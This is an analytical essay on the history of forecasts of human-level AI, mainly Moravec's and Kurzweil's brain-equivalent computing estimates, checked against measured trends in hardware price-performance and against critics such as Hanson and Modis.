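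He later gave the book's date for humanlike performance as about 2028. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he described it as "ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years". That price is ten times the one in the 1988 forecast, which is equivalent to a difference of about five years if price-performance doubles every 18 months.

His dates had already moved a long way before 1988, as his 2004 account shows:

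| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million connected chips, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A 1,000-dollar personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A 1,000-dollar personal computer | Before 2030 |

Moravec's predicted date moved later between 1974 and 1988 mostly because he changed his view of what people would pay. He first imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, then an effort like that of the weapons laboratories, and finally an ordinary purchase. He also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but that accounts for only about five years of the delay. In 1998 he raised the estimate tenfold again, but the date stayed about the same because new data showed that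 computing was getting cheaper faster than he had thought.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's former adviser, read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for its publisher. His *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) recommended publication but called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". By Moravec's account, McCarthy believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead. If that is right, even a perfectly accurate forecast of computer power cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive.

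### Whose computers set the pace?

Moravec replied to this view that AI had never been fairly tested. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's brain by his conversion. Money was short and the number of research groups grew, so as the price of computing fell, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. He argued that AI improves at about the same rate as the hardware available to its researchers.

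Hanson said the paper made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but he asked whose MIPS were supposed to drive progress. If progress depended on the typical researcher's MIPS, funders could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the most powerful computer that any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show that this maximum had also stood still for thirty years. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, a kind of supercomputer, before 1990.

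In 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of adapting his robot-mapping program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, because the processors spent so long communicating. His desktop workstation already had 20 MIPS. He also calculated that firing researchers and giving all the equipment to 1% of the AI laboratories would make each of those laboratories' computers 100 times as powerful. At one doubling a year, this would put them only about seven years ahead.

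He then gave an example in which 1,000 researchers share a budget of 200 million dollars a year, half for salaries and half for computers. Each researcher starts with 100 MIPS, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Their computers are powerful enough in year 20. If the funders fire half the researchers and spend the savings on hardware, those who remain have powerful enough computers in year 19. With 125 researchers it takes until year 17, and with ten until year 14. But those ten would have to make all the discoveries that 1,000 people would have made in 20 years. Moravec didn't think they could, because AI required a lot of trial and error.

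This answers the suggestion about firing researchers, but it weakens his original claim, because hardware alone doesn't determine the date if the number of researchers matters. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked a formula for how discoveries depend on both people and computers. Without one, and if adding researchers never made each of them less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still thought computing power set the pace under the conditions of 1998.

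Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting had improved along with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained, and faster computers might help much less with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous amounts of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, and Moravec gave no separate argument that it would.

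### Training the machines

In the 1998 paper, Moravec observed that each animal has to learn for itself, whereas a program that one machine has learned can be copied to others. He expected manufacturers to use large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in a robot, to process large sets of training data under careful human supervision. They would then copy the results into huge numbers of robots with smaller processors.

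Moravec based this idea on programs he already knew. Speech recognition software, for instance, took months or years to train, but every customer's copy worked from the first day. AI companies now work in much the same way. They train a model once in a data centre and run copies on far less hardware, although most copies answer questions on screens rather than control robots.

Central training also weakens his argument for waiting. If a supercomputer learned to do human work, its owner could copy the result and have more than one artificial person. Each copy would still need a powerful computer to run on, but much of the research could be finished before such computers became cheap.

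### Why the robots come later than the hardware

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec described four generations of general-purpose robots, each with the computing power he assigned to a different animal. By 2010, robots with the mind of a lizard and 5,000 MIPS would do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the rubbish, but wouldn't adapt to situations outside their programming. The second generation, with a mouse's 100,000 MIPS, would learn from success and failure. The third, with a monkey's 5 million MIPS, would rehearse tasks in a simulated world before trying them. The fourth, with 100 million MIPS, would reason abstractly and match human intelligence by 2040.

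This is ten to twenty years after he expected the hardware. Part of the difference comes from a slower hardware forecast. He wrote in 1999 that it would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace" to make a typical personal computer a million times as powerful. That implies a doubling every 18 to 24 months, although he wrote in the same article that computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s. At that rate, the millionfold increase would take 20 years.

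The rest of the delay comes from developing the robots. Moravec had told his commentators that he wanted to follow the evolution of vertebrates, compressing some 400 million years into four decades. He found this reassuring because evolution had shown that a path of small, useful steps existed. But each step would take time, because companies would have to sell one generation of robots to pay for the next, and the third generation's simulated worlds would require thousands of programmers, as well as robots to gather experience.

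This timetable depended little on hardware, as its first step shows. If computers had kept doubling in speed every year, a good desktop machine would have had about 2 million MIPS by 2010, 400 times what Moravec thought a lizard-like robot needed. Even so, no household robot on sale in 2010 could do the range of chores he described.

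## How did Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil used Moravec's method, but with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power and a faster growth rate for computers. He also proposed a general law to explain why this growth would outlast any particular kind of chip.

Kurzweil worked out his forecasts in three books and an essay between 1990 and 2005. His two best-known forecasts were that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that, by 2045, the computers built in a single year would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined. He called the second development the singularity.

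### A range of fifty years

In 1990 Kurzweil was still cautious about dates. In *Passing the Turing Test*, an excerpt from his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he predicted that no single day would settle whether a machine had passed the test. He imagined a newspaper report in which a university announces that its program has passed, and well-known experts complain that the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time.

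He expected such reports to begin in the first decade of the new century, followed by at least several decades of argument. He thought the real achievement would come when no reasonable person familiar with the field doubted that computers could pass, which he placed between 2020 and 2070.

Kurzweil gave no calculation in the passage for his range of 2020 to 2070. He compared it with Turing's 1950 forecast that machines would succeed by 2000. If Kurzweil's range was right, success would take 70 to 120 years instead of 50. He thought Turing's forecast would still be not bad for such a long-term prediction, and added that his own might be no more accurate.

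### A brain for 1,000 dollars by 2020

Nine years later he had a calculation. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), estimated the brain's computing power by counting its parts:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's figure, although a "calculation" at one connection is simpler than a computer instruction. Kurzweil called his estimate "conservatively high" and noted that other estimates were between ten and a thousand times lower.

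In 1997, $2,000 worth of chips designed for neural networks could perform about 2 billion connection calculations per second. They had to become 10 million times as fast to match the brain, which takes about 23 doublings. Kurzweil assumed one doubling a year, arguing that Moore's law would double both the number of processors on a chip and their speed every two years, making the chip four times as powerful. This gave him 2020. A doubling every 18 months, which fits Moravec's dates best, gives 2032.

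Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain around 2010. An ordinary personal computer would take until 2025, because general-purpose chips are less efficient at neural computing. He preferred the estimate of 2020 because he expected most computing to be neural by then.

The book then describes life in four future years.

| Year | Computing power | Machines and people |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,000 dollars buys about a trillion calculations per second | Computers fail the Turing test, but more people expect them to pass within one or two decades |
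| 2019 | A 4,000-dollar device roughly matches a human brain | Many reports of computers passing, which informed observers reject |
| 2029 | 1,000 dollars buys the power of about 1,000 brains | Computers routinely pass versions of the test that seem valid |
| 2099 | One cent buys a billion times the power of all human brains | No clear distinction between humans and computers |

People have judged Kurzweil by his exact wording for 2019 and 2029. For 2019, he predicted "prevalent reports of computers passing the Turing Test", but wrote that these tests would fall short of the standards set by knowledgeable observers, for example in the skill of the judge and the length of the interview. He expected "a consensus that computers have not yet passed a valid Turing Test", with growing controversy on the point. Computers "routinely pass apparently valid forms of the Turing Test" only in the chapter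 on 2029, where people still argue about whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its diversity.

AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil* lists "Computers routinely pass the Turing Test" as his forecast for 2019 and marks it incorrect, but Kurzweil's chapter on 2019 predicts the opposite.

### The nine years between the hardware and the mind

Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would require the right software as well as enough computing power, and he expected researchers to get that software largely by copying the brain. In *'Human' machines*, a 1999 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, he predicted that by 2029 people would be able to scan someone's brain, record every detail relevant to how it processes information, and recreate those processes in a computer. He predicted that this would be routine by 2040.

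Kurzweil did not think a machine would need a complete copy of the brain to pass the Turing test. In his scenario for 2029, researchers have decoded many of the brain's specialised regions, but fewer than half.

In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil supported this timetable with more exponential trends. AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, lists them: the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, the databases of scans were doubling in size about as often, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He concluded that both the hardware and the software would be ready by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never expressed software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress.

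This is the weakest step in Kurzweil's argument for 2029. An exponential trend gives a date only if one knows what level it has to reach. Kurzweil had a hardware target of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, but he had no similar figure for how much scanning data, or how much understanding of it, a humanlike program would need. If the data double every year and he underestimated the amount needed by a factor of 1,000, the date comes about ten years later. If scientists can't turn the data into working programs, more data may not help.

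IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports a similar complaint from neuroscientists and AI researchers, that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do this. Kurzweil was confident enough to bet $20,000 on 2029 against the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor.

### One technology after another

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by about 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that computing would keep improving anyway, because Moore's law was only the latest example of a much older pattern.

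According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods it has produced to create the next ones. He applied this to both living things and technology. In his account, the first cells took billions of years to evolve, while later major changes in body plans took tens of millions. People took tens of thousands of years to develop early tools such as fire and the wheel, but by AD 1000 a fundamental change of technique took only a century or two.

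Kurzweil had better data for computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five kinds of technology: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

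Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it approaches its limits. But he argued that reaching those limits gives people a strong reason to develop another technology, and that the series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. He calculated that one cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as the human brain.

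This argument depends on when each new technology arrives, because S-curves can add up to almost any kind of growth. Suppose each technology makes computing 1,000 times cheaper over 20 years and then levels off. If the next technology is ready at that moment, the cost keeps halving about every two years in the long run. If the next one takes another 20 years to arrive, the cost halves only about every four years in the long run. If it never arrives, the cost stops falling.

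Kurzweil argued that the next computing technology would arrive on time because this had happened in four earlier transitions. That is a respectable record, but it doesn't guarantee a fifth success, particularly when the new technology has to compete with chips that thousands of engineers have spent decades improving.

Kurzweil also considered the objection that growth always runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He answered that technology builds on its own earlier results and on the variety of its surroundings, both of which he considered relatively unbounded. Matter and energy would eventually set a limit, but not within this century, according to his models.

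### The equations

In the 2001 essay Kurzweil also gave a mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model has two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C₁W

And knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, since better computers help people to design the next ones:

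dW/dt = C₂V

Substituting one into the other gives:

dW/dt = C₁C₂W

Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the amount that already exists. If there is some knowledge to start with, both *W* and *V* grow exponentially at the constant rate C₁C₂, which is ordinary Moore's-law growth.

Kurzweil then added the amount of money spent on computing, *N*, which was also growing exponentially. More money buys more computers, so knowledge now accumulates faster:

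dW/dt = C₂NV = C₁C₂NW

The growth rate is now C₁C₂N, and it rises as spending rises. If spending grows at a rate *r*, so that N = e^(rt), the solution is:

W = W₀ × exp[(C₁C₂/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

There is an exponential inside the exponent, so this is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay is slightly wrong. It has *t*² in the exponent, which is faster than exponential growth but slower than a double exponential.)

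The result depends entirely on the two assumptions. Kurzweil considered the first one cautious, because inventions usually multiply each other's effects rather than add to them. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, the model would produce the 1/(T − t) curve, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. The second assumption is generous, because it means that an hour of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, even after people have made many of the easy discoveries. Hanson had objected to this kind of assumption in 1998, arguing that chips had become harder to design.

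Kurzweil's own numbers also suggest that it is wrong. He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data, where *y* is the year:

calculations per second for 1,000 dollars = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

In this formula, the growth rate becomes 3.4 times as high over a century, or about a third higher every 25 years. In the model, however, the growth rate is proportional to spending. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected annual spending on computing to rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, which in the model should make the growth rate ten times as high in 25 years. The model and the data agree only if each extra dollar contributes much less than the one before, an effect the model leaves out.

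The formula fits the old data and reproduces the dates in his essay. The last column below shows when computers would reach the same points if growth stayed at the formula's rate for 2000, a doubling about every 14 months.

| What the money buys | Kurzweil's date | Date if growth had stopped accelerating in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for 1,000 dollars | 2023 | 2028 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2048 |
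| All human brains for 1,000 dollars | 2049 | 2068 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 | 2088 |

The double exponential changes the first date only slightly but the later ones a great deal. Two years earlier, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had doubted that it was real. He suggested that the growth rate might only seem to be rising because designers had recently learned to make chips do several things at once, which let them benefit from the number of transistors as well as their speed. That would be a one-time gain, so he used ordinary exponential growth for the book's forecasts.

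### Twenty thousand years of progress

The most striking claim in the 2001 essay is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001. Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade then brings progress at up to twice the original rate, the next at up to four times, and so on through ten doublings:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

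The essay gives only the answer, but the same method reproduces another of his figures, that a century of progress would take just 25 calendar years:

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100 years

This method overstates the total because it counts each decade at the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total for the century is about 14,800 years of progress. The doubling time affects the total far more, because if the rate doubled every 20 years instead of every ten, even Kurzweil's way of counting would give only 1,240 years.

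He estimated that the twentieth century had brought about 25 years of progress by the same standard. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, he concluded that the next century would bring almost a thousand times as much technical change. This follows from his assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. But there is no unit for progress in general. Kurzweil used the time between "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, which he thought was halving every decade. People can disagree about which changes are fundamental, so the figure of 20,000 years is much less reliable than his figures for computing speed.

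Kurzweil used this arithmetic to defend one of the best-known warnings about technology, Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted Kurzweil's timescale but concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil rejected this remedy but agreed with Joy that the dangers were feasible. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that work requiring a hundred years at the current rate would take only 25.

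### What 2045 measures

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the combined capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second. For 10 billion people, that is 10¹⁶ each, half his earlier figure. With computing power doubling every year or faster, the lower estimate makes the dates at most a year earlier.

AI Impacts reconstructs how he got from there to 2045. In the early 2030s, 1,000 dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend a trillion (10¹²) dollars a year on computing. The new computers built each year would then have a combined power of:

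(10¹² ÷ 1,000) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

Every year, in other words, people would build as much computing power as all human brains contain. Kurzweil did not consider this a singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the same spending would give:

(10¹² ÷ 1,000) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

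Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045 because he expected computing power to reach a billion times that of all human brains by then, a level at which he thought change would be disruptive enough to deserve the name.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events Kurzweil predicted for the 2030s would not already transform society, before machine intelligence reaches his threshold of a billion, and I. J. Good would presumably have asked the same question. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a computer that reached the human level would "necessarily soar past it", since machines can copy what they learn and think faster than people. A billion works better as an upper limit, a point by which something dramatic should surely have happened. If he had chosen a million, his date would have been roughly 2041.

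The calculation also depends on very fast growth between 2032 and 2045. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, so computing power for a given price would have to double about every five months. Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s went up to 10²⁹ calculations per second for all the computers built in a year, and from there a doubling every eight months is enough. If computing power doubled only once a year, the fastest rate he had found in the twentieth century, the computers would reach his threshold between 2052 and 2062.

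AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compared the computers built in one year with all the brains in existence, when the fair comparison is with all the computers in use. This probably makes little difference, since computers last only a few years.

Either of Kurzweil's forecasts could come true without the other. Judges can test the 2029 forecast by conversing with one machine, while the 2045 forecast is about the total computing power of new hardware produced each year. Whether the world has reached that total depends on prices, spending and an estimate of the brain's computing power that nobody can check directly. A machine might pass the Turing test in 2029 and computing might then stop getting cheaper, or factories might produce 10³⁵ calculations per second of new hardware a year while nobody knew how to make it think like a person.

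Kurzweil also expected humans to merge with the machines. In a statement reported in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, he described 2045 as the time when humans would multiply their effective intelligence. In the first chapter of his 2005 book, available online as The Kurzweil Library's *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that growth would still be mathematically finite but would look almost vertical to anyone who had not merged with the technology. Kurzweil thought people could say a good deal about what would come after the singularity, while Vinge thought nobody could see past it.

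### Modis and the milestones

One of the most persistent critics of the 2005 book had discovered much the same pattern himself. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, recalled that he had thought he was the first to find it, and had later kept his distance from the people who believed in a singularity because they sounded unscientific to him. (The makers of a BBC science programme then found his own work "too speculative".)

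Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe from thirteen sources, including his own list, and combined them into a set of "canonical milestones". Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reproduces a chart of them from Kurzweil's website. The milestones get closer together over time, which Kurzweil took to mean that progress was accelerating. Modis fitted an S-curve to them and estimated that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. In 2002 he predicted that it would soon begin to fall.

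In his review of the book, Modis complained of vague definitions, unchecked data and missing estimates of uncertainty, and called the result a kind of "para-science". These complaints are fair, but milestone charts have a deeper problem, which affects Modis's own chart as much as Kurzweil's.

People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose a historian picks one milestone from about a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before. Kurzweil's chart plots the gaps against the age of the events, both on logarithmic scales, where these milestones form a straight line that seems to show enormous acceleration. But the line would come from how the historian chose the milestones, and they would crowd together at the date when the historian made the list. A historian who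 chose the same way in 1900 would have found them crowding together in 1900. Using thirteen sources protects against one person's tastes, but it doesn't help if all thirteen share the bias toward recent events.

The chart still supports the modest conclusion that human culture changes far faster than species evolve, and that industrial societies change faster than farming societies did. No reasonable choice of milestones would reverse that order. But the chart can't show whether the acceleration will continue or when it will end. The calculation for 2045 doesn't depend on the chart, since it uses only the price of computing, the amount spent on it and the estimate of the brain's computing capacity.

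Modis later tried to test the exponential curve against his S-curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update with twenty more years of data, he calculated that exponential growth implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next one at around 2033. The test is weak because there is no rule for recognising a milestone. Somebody who favoured the exponential could propose the smartphone for 2008 and neural networks for 2015, and Modis could only reply that these were not important enough.

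Modis also argued that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he equated Kurzweil's "knee", the stage at which people begin to notice an exponential trend, with the point at which an S-curve starts to fall below the exponential. He concluded that only about a tenfold increase remained. On a standard S-curve, the percentage shortfall below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached, so a quantity that is 10% below the exponential has reached 10% of its maximum.

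But where the knee of an exponential appears depends on the graph's scale, and it doesn't show that growth has begun to fall below an exponential. Until growth does, the data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is, because a curve with a ceiling ten thousand times higher would look the same so far.

Kurzweil had answered the general point in his 2001 essay, before Modis reviewed the book, by arguing that as each technology levels off, another takes over. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) accepted that S-curves follow one another, but insisted that periods of slow growth lie between them, and ruled out runaway exponential growth up to the middle of the century. Kurzweil had pointed to such pauses in his own charts of computer memory and communications, but the two disagreed about how long they last. The record of twentieth-century computing supports Kurzweil,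 because the price of a calculation kept falling through four changes of technology without a long interruption. Neither had a measure that could settle the question for progress as a whole.

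## Did computing power grow as the forecasts assumed?

Computing has kept getting cheaper since the 1990s, but more slowly than Kurzweil projected. Around 2005, the price-performance of ordinary processors began to improve much more slowly. Graphics chips partly made up for the slowdown, mainly for programs that can do many calculations at once, such as neural networks. Moravec's forecast of when the hardware would arrive has still held up, unlike Kurzweil's.

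### The rate before and after 2005

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to personal computers. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued his work to 2022 with standard speed tests of processors, mostly from servers. Both adjusted prices for inflation. Their growth rates imply these doubling times for price-performance:

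| Period | Hardware | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | Processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.5 years |
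| 2005–2015 | Processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | Processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 21 years |

Moravec and Kurzweil were therefore right that price-performance was doubling about every year when they wrote. If they relied on that rate, they were wrong to expect it to last.

The 21-year figure is an average of four tests that gave very different results. On the two tests that let a chip work on many tasks at once, price-performance doubled every six or seven years. On one of the tests that time a single task, computing became more expensive after 2015, which Coyle and Hampton think may reflect AI demand and pandemic chip shortages. They date the general slowdown to the mid-2010s, but in their own price figures the rate of improvement had already halved after 2005.

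### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described the relationship in 1974, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains how it worked. If a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor of 1.4, about twice as many transistors fit on the same chip. Each can switch 1.4 times as fast, and each switch takes about 1/2.8 of the energy. The chip's total power stays the same:

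2 × 1.4 × 1/2.8 = 1

This effect, called Dennard scaling, let designers raise the clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second) with every new generation of chips.

It ended in the mid-2000s because manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much. Transistors that switch at lower voltages leak more current when they are off. The energy of a switch depends on the square of the voltage, so if the voltage stays fixed, shrinking the transistor saves much less energy:

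2 × 1.4 × 1/1.4 = 2

*Future computing boosts will need a revolution*, a news item on Kurzweil's own website, the Kurzweil Library, reported that clock speeds had levelled off at around 3 gigahertz (three billion steps a second) in 2005. Each generation of chips would now use twice as much power as the last if clock speeds kept rising. All of that power turns into heat, and air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip.

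Transistors kept shrinking, so manufacturers could fit more on each chip, and they used the extra ones to build several processors, or cores. More cores speed up a program only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. The National Research Council warned that chips with many cores would also run into power limits within a few years, and suggested designing chips for particular kinds of calculation.

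### Graphics chips and shorter numbers

Graphics processing units (GPUs) were already chips of that kind. Manufacturers developed them to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same simple calculation for a huge number of points. Neural networks also consist largely of simple calculations that don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could use the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their computing speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. For GPUs commonly used by AI researchers, it doubled every 2.1 years, but Epoch AI suspects that this partly reflects laboratories choosing better GPUs over time. For the GPUs that offered the best value in each month, doubling took almost three years.

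The pace has picked up more recently. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance that the average dollar spent on AI chips buys doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. Three years is a short period for measuring a trend, and performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then rose faster when buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

These rates also depend on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) a chip uses for each number. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits. Numbers with 16 bits are much less accurate, but a chip can process more of them in the same time, and they are usually accurate enough for neural networks. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32 bits throughout so that old and new chips are comparable, but this leaves out much of what newer chips can do for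 AI.

The choice of numerical precision can change the measured growth rate of price-performance as well as its level. Bergal (2019), as cited by Epoch AI, estimated that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years with a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI thinks the last figure rests on too few chips, and in its own data found almost the same rate at 16 bits as at 32.

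Part of the gain from lower precision can't be repeated indefinitely. Going from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and 4, takes only three steps, and there is little room below that. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports that speed at a fixed 16 bits grew by 36% a year, with further gains from special circuits and number formats for AI.

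### When did 1,000 dollars buy Moravec's brain?

Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and expected that much computing power to cost about 1,000 dollars in the 2020s. Kurzweil's estimate was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Both can be tested against a single product, the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card for gamers that Nvidia launched in September 2018 at a starting price of 999 dollars. The table uses Nvidia's figures for the card's maximum speed.

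| Precision | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10¹³ | About 7 times too slow | About 1,500 times too slow |
| 16-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | Fast enough | About 190 times too slow |
| 8-bit | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | Twice as fast as needed | About 90 times too slow |

In 2018, 1,000 dollars bought enough computing power to match Moravec's figure at 16-bit precision. The card is only half as fast if it keeps its running totals at 32 bits, which would delay the date slightly. The 2018 date fits the price in HumanProgress' *Vastly cheaper computation*, which was three cents for a billion operations per second in late 2017. At that price, Moravec's figure would have cost 3,000 dollars.

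At 32-bit precision, 10¹⁴ operations per second became available for about 1,000 dollars in 1998 money around 2025. In January of that year Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, which slightly exceeds that speed. It cost 1,999 dollars, or roughly 1,000 in 1998 dollars. The rest of the computer adds hundreds of dollars.

Both dates fall in or near the decade Moravec forecast, partly because he named a later decade than his own growth rate implied.

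But a graphics card can't do everything an ordinary processor can, and Moravec measured general-purpose instructions. He made this distinction himself when he put Deep Blue's general-purpose power at only a thousand MIPS, against 3 million for chess. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per step at 4 billion steps a second, reaches about 256,000 MIPS, or about 1/400 of his figure for the brain. So the forecast succeeds only if a brain's work can be divided up as neatly as a neural network's. Edge detection in the retina, which was Moravec's starting point, can be divided this way.

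Moravec's forecast for memory was less accurate. He noticed that computers usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and estimated that the brain's synapses store about 100 million megabytes. The RTX 2080 Ti has 11,000 megabytes, about 9,000 times less. Hard disks that hold 100 million megabytes cost a couple of thousand dollars, but they are far too slow for a processor to work through all that data every second.

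### How far short was Kurzweil's machine?

In 2019 a 1,000-dollar card was about 190 times too slow for Kurzweil's estimate at 16-bit precision, and about 1,500 times too slow at 32-bit. His book allowed 4,000 dollars for that year, but four cards would still have been 46 times too slow at 16-bit precision, even with no loss from making them work together.

This may understate the shortfall. Kurzweil counted each signal at a connection as one calculation. A chip usually needs a multiplication and an addition to do this, which Nvidia counts as two operations. The shortfall doubles under Kurzweil's method of counting.

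His starting point shows what went wrong. In 1997, by his account, 2,000 dollars bought 2 billion connection calculations per second. Two RTX 2080 Ti cards could do about 54,000 times as many in 2018, which is nearly 16 doublings in 21 years, or one every 16 months. Kurzweil had assumed one every 12 months. That sounds like a small error, but over two decades it costs five doublings, a factor of about 40. (Most of the remaining gap arises because he treated 2,000 dollars in 1997 as 1,000 dollars in 2020, and because the comparison stops in 2018.)

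At 16-bit precision, the card was seven or eight doublings short of his estimate. At the rates Epoch AI has measured, cards would reach it between 2031 and 2037.

### Was growth ever doubly exponential?

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, wrote that his trajectories "have indeed continued on course". He described 110 years of computing price-performance as "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth" and extended his graph from 2002 to 2008.

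The programmer Dan Luu argues that there was never a double exponential trend. He says Kurzweil took several points from the era of silicon chips, added one much older point from a different trend, and fitted a curve that looks like a cubic. The old point pulls the curve down in the past, which makes it bend upward in the future. Luu accepts that chips briefly improved faster than exponentially, but attributes this to companies racing to beat the industry's official timetable.

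This criticism doesn't apply to Kurzweil's main graph of computing, which has 49 machines and many points from before silicon chips. But Nordhaus's data support the broader criticism. He finds that the cost of computing barely fell before the mid-1940s, with a sudden break in about 1944. After the break, the doubling time lengthened for four decades, fell sharply after 1985 and rose again after 1995. A smooth curve through the whole century makes the break and the faster growth between 1985 and 1995 look like steady acceleration.

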